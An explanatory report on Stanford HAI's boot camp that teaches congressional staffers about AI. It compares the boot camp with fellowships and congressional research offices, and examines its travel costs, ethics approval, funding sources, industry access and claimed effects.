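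Four days after the staffers returned, Obernolte and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft AI bill. It would require large developers to undergo outside safety audits twice a year and bar states from passing new AI regulations for three years. The Information Technology Industry Council praised it, while the watchdog group Public Citizen objected that it would stop states from responding to real harms. A draft that long must have been nearly finished before the staffers flew to Austin, so the trip probably did little to shape it. The trip could matter more when the same offices negotiate changes.

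The Austin trip and the boot camp were the same length, and Lieu's office sent people on both in 2026. Nvidia and Google were on both programs. Academics did most of the other teaching at Stanford, and most of them had no bill to promote. The hosts in Austin, however, were companies with a direct interest in the legislation their guests were working on.

### Fellowships

A fellowship puts a specialist in a congressional office for months. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has long placed scientists in government, and in 2023 it recruited a special "Rapid Response AI Cohort". One member was Kiri Wagstaff, who had spent 19 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where the work included machine learning for space exploration. Wagstaff (2025) reports interviewing on August 15, receiving an offer on August 18 and flying to Washington on August 30.

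Wagstaff then served as AI adviser to Sen. Mark Kelly until 2024 (Wagstaff 2026). Kelly's office therefore had an adviser with a doctorate in computer science while it was considering AI policy. But fellows leave, and by 2026 the Kelly aide on the boot camp's list was covering AI along with several other subjects. The three-day boot camp could help that aide but couldn't replace a specialist.

HAI's own fellowship places Stanford students in technology policy jobs in Washington. Three of the students describe their work in Stanford HAI's *Tech Ethics & Policy* (2024). The students have recent technical training but less experience than someone like Wagstaff.

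### Congress's own researchers

Congress needs more expertise than many other legislatures because it writes more of its own laws. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress, contrasts it with parliamentary systems, where civil servants in the executive branch do more to develop policy. Over the past century Congress built up its own support staff, including the Congressional Research Service, the Congressional Budget Office, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs. The Office of Technology Assessment existed mainly to assess new technology, but Congress closed it in 1995, and none of the remaining support agencies has that as its main purpose.

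In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Max Moran (2026) argues for rebuilding that office. Moran writes for the Revolving Door Project, a group that scrutinizes the executive branch. The office studied questions from acid rain to the accuracy of polygraph tests, and gave lawmakers a source of advice outside the industry concerned. According to Moran, six of the largest technology companies now employ more than 350 lobbyists, or two for every three members of Congress.

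That number is a good argument for having technical advisers whom no company pays. Congress might not need a new office for them, since it could also hire AI specialists for the research services it already has. That would be quicker, and those services have survived the changes of party control that ended the old office. But staff at a new office could specialize in technology and publish long assessments, without having to fit AI in among requests on every other subject.

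### How the options compare

| Option | Length | Place | Reach | Sponsor | Teachers or advisers | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAI boot camp | Three days a year | Stanford | 24 to 32 staffers per edition | Stanford | Mostly Stanford academics | Broad survey, usually an hour per subject |
| Johns Hopkins session | One day at most | Washington | About 50 staffers | Johns Hopkins | University experts | Introduction |
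| Princeton precepts | Two afternoons | Washington | Small groups, shared with agencies | Princeton | University faculty | Case studies and discussion |
| ITI Institute trip | Three days | Austin | 12 staffers | Technology industry | Executives and lobbyists | Company tours and briefings |
| AAAS AI fellowship | About a year | Congressional offices | One office per fellow | AAAS | The fellow | Daily advice on actual bills |
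| Congressional Research Service | Permanent | Washington | All of Congress | Congress | Its own analysts | Briefings on many subjects |
| Revived technology office | Permanent, if funded | Washington | All of Congress | Congress | Its own specialists | Full technical assessments |

Short courses are the easiest way to reach many offices, but their lessons go out of date quickly. The staffers who came to Stanford in 2022 attended before ChatGPT was released, and some will have changed jobs since. Princeton's half-day course in Washington is easier to repeat than a trip to California, so it is better suited to keeping people up to date. The boot camp's advantage is that staffers from both parties spend three days together and meet dozens of researchers.

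Fellows can keep learning as the technology changes, and they can explain a clause the day it arrives. But putting one in every member's office would take 535 specialists each year. A permanent research office could serve every office with far fewer people and keep track of its past advice. Its budget would depend on the majority party, though, and it might have to criticize bills that party supports.

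The Obernolte–Trahan draft would rely on safety audits. Judging whether an audit could detect a dangerous model takes technical knowledge, and the knowledge needed may change from one version of the text to the next. A fellow or permanent analyst could help a staffer negotiating the bill work through those changes, while a staffer who had only attended the boot camp would have to call one of the professors they met there.

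## Who pays, what influence is claimed and what critics say

Stanford pays for each staffer's flight, hotel, local transport and meals. In 2024 this came to about $1,618 for the legislative director of Rep. Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, according to the form Stanford HAI completed after the trip. The total covered $515.99 for economy airfare, $117.90 for ground transport, $735 for three nights in a Palo Alto hotel and $249 for meals.

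The first edition cost more per person. LegiStorm's *Aug. 08-Aug. 11, 2022 group trip to Stanford, CA* lists 24 trips costing $51,349 in total, or about $2,140 each. The 2023 figures below come from a filing published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2023), and the 2025 figures come from Stanford HAI's form for a science committee aide.

| Edition | Airfare | Ground transport | Hotel | Meals | Total per person |
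|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | – | – | – | About $2,140 on average |
| 2023 | $666.20 | $190.41 | $735 | $259 | $1,850.61 |
| 2024 | $515.99 | $117.90 | $735 | $249 | $1,617.89 |
| 2025 | $719.03 | $85.40 | $576 | $322 | $1,702.43 |

At these prices, travel for all five editions has cost roughly $230,000. The boot camp's full cost must be much higher, since HAI's 2026 welcome note thanks 18 employees for organizing that year's edition.

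According to LegiStorm's *Privately financed travel increasingly focused on AI* (2024), the boot camp accounted for every privately paid congressional trip about AI in 2022. By July 2024, sponsors had paid nearly $500,000 for 89 such trips that year. The boot camp in August added about $44,000, if every traveler cost as much as Lee's aide.

### How the House approves a trip

Stanford gives each House invitee the invitation list, a sponsor form and an hourly agenda to send to the House Ethics Committee. In 2024, HAI asked for the paperwork by Monday, July 8, in an acceptance letter dated Friday, July 5. HAI also planned to book flights within days, well before the committee ruled.

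The House Committee on Ethics sends its decision to the staffer and doesn't notify Stanford. Its approval letters carry the names of its Republican chairman and senior Democrat. The committee approved an appropriations aide's trip on July 29, a week before departure (House Committee on Ethics, 2024). In 2023 and 2025, the letters came five days before departure.

After the trip, Stanford has 10 days to give each staffer a list of the actual costs, and the staffer has 15 days to file it with the clerk of the House. A supervising member of Congress must also sign a certification that the trip was connected with official duties and would not make the staffer appear to be using public office for private gain.

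HAI told the 2024 group that under the rules it couldn't pay for their taxis to the airport in Washington, because the 72-hour limit would then start with the taxi ride and the program already filled all 72 hours.

As a university, Stanford has more freedom than most sponsors. An ordinary sponsor that employs a federal lobbyist can host House staffers only at a one-day event, with one night's lodging, or two if it explains why. Its lobbyists can have almost no part in planning the trip and cannot accompany the staffers. A university is exempt from these limits even if it employs lobbyists. It must still promise that no registered lobbyist or foreign agent is paying for any of the trip, and whoever signs the form must not be a lobbyist.

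The exemption lets a university that lobbies Congress teach congressional staff for three days, which a technology company with lobbyists couldn't do. But the one-day limit also doesn't apply to sponsors with no lobbyists of their own, which is presumably how the ITI Institute could run a three-day trip while its parent organization lobbied.

### Where Stanford gets the money

Best of AI, a news summary site, names the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation as the main funder of the 2023 boot camp and cites Wald as saying that HAI's policy division takes no corporate money. *Stanford hosts an intensive AI boot camp for congressional staffers* also names the foundation. Both summaries appear to draw on a report by Nitasha Tiku of The Washington Post, so they don't confirm each other.

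The travel disclosures do not mention the foundation. Stanford's forms for 2023, 2024 and 2025 list only HAI or the university as paying for the trip. House rules require a sponsor that has accepted outside money "intended directly or indirectly to finance" such a trip to name each donor and attach a disclosure form from each. Stanford's 2024 sponsor form lists no additional donor.

Both accounts could be true. The foundation may have given HAI a general grant for its policy work, which HAI then chose to spend on the boot camp. But if the foundation gave the money specifically for the boot camp, the rule would seem to cover it. The public filings show how much Stanford spent on a staffer's hotel but not who gave Stanford the money. HAI could settle the question by publishing the terms of the grant.

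Wald's assurance also covered only the policy division. HAI as a whole has research partnerships with companies, and Vanessa Parli manages both these partnerships and HAI's policy engagement, according to Stanford HAI's 2026 booklet. She was also due to moderate that year's business panel. HAI may still keep the partnership and policy budgets separate.

Many of the other ties are personal. HAI's supporters have included Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder who also helped start the AI company Inflection. Landay's professorship is named after two technology investors, and Brynjolfsson's bears the name of Jerry Yang, a co-founder of Yahoo. James Manyika of Google and the venture capitalist Heidi Roizen were on HAI's advisory council when they spoke at the 2023 boot camp. Jack Clark of Anthropic, who spoke on the same panel as Roizen, co-chaired the committee that steers HAI's AI Index. These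 connections help explain how HAI attracts prominent speakers. They also mean that some of the boot camp's industry speakers have a say in HAI's other work.

### What HAI claims the boot camp has achieved

Stanford HAI made its boldest claims in its article on the 2023 edition. It reported that someone from the first year had joined President Biden's cabinet, and that others had taken leadership positions at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards.

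The cabinet member appears to be Katherine Tai, since Wald told VentureBeat that a House Ways and Means Committee aide at the 2019 course had become the US trade representative. But that was the joint course on cybersecurity and AI, before HAI ran its own, and a few days at Stanford are unlikely to explain why a trade lawyer got the top trade job. HAI didn't name the people at NIST or the White House office, so outsiders can't check when they attended or whether their new work involved AI. HAI said only that former participants held these jobs, and didn't claim that the boot camp had helped them get there.

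HAI also published a testimonial from a counsel for the House Judiciary Committee, who reported gaining "a more nuanced understanding" of AI's potential and risks and recommended the course to every congressional staffer. This is a good sign, but HAI chose the quotation, and the counsel doesn't mention any bill, hearing or decision in it that the course affected.

Repeat attendance is better evidence that offices value the course. Rep. Dan Crenshaw's office sent its legislative director in 2022 and its chief of staff in 2024. Rep. Eugene Vindman's office sent its chief of staff in 2025, and its legislative director was on the 2026 list. These are busy people for an office to be without for most of a week, even in August. But an office could keep accepting because the trip is free and pleasant, and its staff could enjoy the course without doing anything differently afterward.

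It would be more impressive if offices had started leading on AI after sending someone to Stanford. The best-known cases don't follow that order:

- Obernolte's aide on the 2026 list had already helped draft, negotiate and publish the House AI task force's report. The office also sent someone in 2022, before the task force existed, so that earlier trip could have contributed. But Obernolte has a master's degree in AI and needed no boot camp to become interested in it.
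- Anna Eshoo's office sent a health adviser in 2024. By October 2023 Eshoo was already co-chairing the Congressional AI Caucus and co-sponsoring a major AI research bill.
- Mark Kelly's aide had worked on the release of the senator's AI road map before attending in 2026, and Kelly had employed a specialist AI adviser two years before that.

The Obernolte–Trahan draft bill also came out before the 2026 edition. In all these cases, it is at least as likely that an office attended because it was interested in AI as that it became interested by attending. The boot camp could still have improved what these offices wrote later, for instance by helping an aide spot a bad definition or giving them an expert to call, but a list of participants and bills wouldn't show that.

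### How HAI could test its effects

HAI has published no evaluation of what staffers learn or how they use it. Wald told VentureBeat that the aim is to give them tools for critical thinking, not to tell them what to do. If so, HAI should first test whether staffers understand AI better after the course, which it could do without tracing the course's effect on any law.

Rejected applicants are a much better comparison group for participants than congressional staff in general. They also wanted to attend, and many do similar jobs. Comparing participants with all staff wouldn't work, because people who apply already care about AI and often handle it for their office, so they would probably know more about it even without the course.

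Tiku reported that hundreds of people applied for the boot camp's 28 places in 2023, according to an extract in *UAE taps new help to gin up good press* (2023). HAI therefore turned away at least six people for every one it accepted.

HAI's selection would still distort a simple comparison, since HAI may choose the more senior or better-informed applicants. A lottery could fix this. HAI would group suitable applicants by party, chamber and type of job, then draw names at random within each group. This would keep the class balanced while leaving the choice between similar applicants to chance. Everyone would take the same short test before the course, soon after it and a year later.

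One edition might be enough to detect a large effect. If 200 people applied and all took the test, a real difference between the 28 participants and the other 172 would have to be about 2.8 × √(1/28 + 1/172), or 0.57 standard deviations, to have the usual 80 percent chance of being detected. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread.) The two-point rise on a ten-point scale that inspired the original cyber course would almost certainly be large enough. Five editions with the same acceptance rate and about 130 participants in total would lower the threshold to roughly 0.26.

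Rejected applicants might not bother to take three tests, and a test can't measure a staffer's judgment in a negotiation. A year later, HAI could also ask both groups how often they had consulted a researcher and whether they had changed a bill or hearing as a result. Those answers would be less reliable than test scores but much more informative than more testimonials.

### Access for the technology industry

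Critics of sponsored travel say it gives companies privileged access to the people who write rules for them. *Congressional Staff Mingled With AI Giants Over Summer Break* (Moore, 2025) describes trips staffers took in August 2025 that included conferences and tours with Google, Meta, Palantir and SpaceX. Moore argued that such trips let executives and lobbyists make their case directly, usually without watchdog groups to provide balance.

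Part of this criticism applies to the boot camp. Moore reported that the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had recently pledged to fund a $100 million political committee to prevent stricter AI regulation. That same August, Andreessen Horowitz's head of AI policy was on the boot camp's business panel and OpenAI's chief financial officer spoke at its keynote dinner, so staffers could have heard from two of the committee's main backers in one evening.

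Companies had little of the formal teaching time. Of about 20 hours of sessions in 2024, people from industry spoke in Manyika's 45-minute fireside chat and the one-hour business panel. But HAI followed the panel with an hour-long reception where staffers could question the panelists informally, which is useful to a company that wants to get to know the aides working on its issues.

An exchange at the 2023 business panel illustrates both sides of the argument, because it let a staffer question executives in front of reporters and also let Clark propose government action. The staffer, a Republican legislative director, asked Meta and Anthropic what AI companies should do about misinformation before the 2024 election. Clark suggested that the FBI or intelligence agencies brief companies on election manipulation so they would know what to look for.

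HAI's defenders can point out that academics do most of the teaching and don't always present the industry favorably. The 2023 program included an hour on addictive technology with the psychiatrist Anna Lembke. Wald distinguished Stanford from Microsoft by arguing that a company's research ultimately serves its products, whereas a university teaches and can draw on many disciplines. HAI also balances the parties, and staffers' public filings include its agendas. But staffers from both parties can still hear only the companies' side of an issue, and disclosing the agenda doesn't make up for missing speakers.

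The keynote dinners are the weakest point. Huang, Li and Rice, the three people due to discuss American AI in 2026, all had positions with companies that sell AI products or chips, as did all three speakers in 2025. Hammond, an expert interviewed by Transformer, observes that Nvidia has plenty of chip experts but also a clear commercial interest in the rules on chip sales. On December 3, 2026, less than four months after the scheduled dinner, Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing that people appeared to be smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

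Congress needs to hear from Nvidia, and it would be odd to teach chip policy without any chipmakers. Putting a critic on the same stage would be better than excluding chipmakers, though it may be hard to arrange. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor and former White House adviser, argued in 2023 that understanding AI's dangers requires engaging with the people who suffer from them, but that civil society groups have far fewer resources than companies. HAI could help by paying these groups' travel costs, as it does for the staffers.

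### Teaching the people who fund research

Stanford has its own interest in what Congress does. HAI has long campaigned for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal program to give academic researchers computing power and data. Li was on the federal task force that designed it, and Wald co-wrote a 2021 report on how to build it. In January 2023 the task force recommended that Congress provide $2.6 billion, according to Axios' *Universities and nonprofits press Congress* (2023).

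Li and Wald of HAI told about 200 congressional staffers in a Senate office building that universities couldn't afford the chips, data centers and energy for basic research on generative AI, according to TheWrap's *Universities Are Woefully Under-Resourced For AI Research. They’re Fighting To Change That*. Stanford had 300 of the specialized chips used for AI, while Microsoft was expected to have 1.8 million. Eshoo gave the keynote at an HAI event on the NAIRR in October 2023. Stanford HAI's *Legislation Will Bolster Public Sector AI Research* identifies her as a co-sponsor of the CREATE AI Act, which would establish the NAIRR permanently.

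HAI makes the same argument more quietly at the boot camp. In their 2026 welcome note, Landay, Li and Wald cite the need to give policymakers evidence, then immediately state their belief in sustained investment in academic research. They credit decades of publicly funded work for today's most advanced AI. Their readers included staff from both appropriations committees, and the program included a tour of SLAC, which Stanford runs for the Department of Energy.

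There is still a good case for public research money. Wald argued that universities can pursue ideas too slow to interest investors, publish results that companies keep secret, and help train regulators, according to CMSWire's *Universities Woefully Under-Resourced for AI Research Fight for Change*. The point about training makes the boot camp an example of what universities can do for the government. This gives HAI a reason to want staffers to leave with a high opinion of Stanford, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

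The conflict is milder than it first appears. HAI states its position openly, and none of the agendas from 2023 to 2026 has a session on the NAIRR. The appropriations aides were not obvious targets for a funding pitch either. The 2024 aide worked on transportation and housing, and the House committee's 2026 participant runs services for members.

Congress also has few neutral teachers on AI, since companies want favorable rules and advocacy groups have policies to promote. Congress's own research services have no stake in the NAIRR, but they have little AI expertise to spare. HAI could still give an hour of the boot camp to a speaker who thinks the NAIRR money would be better spent elsewhere, such as on government testing of advanced models.
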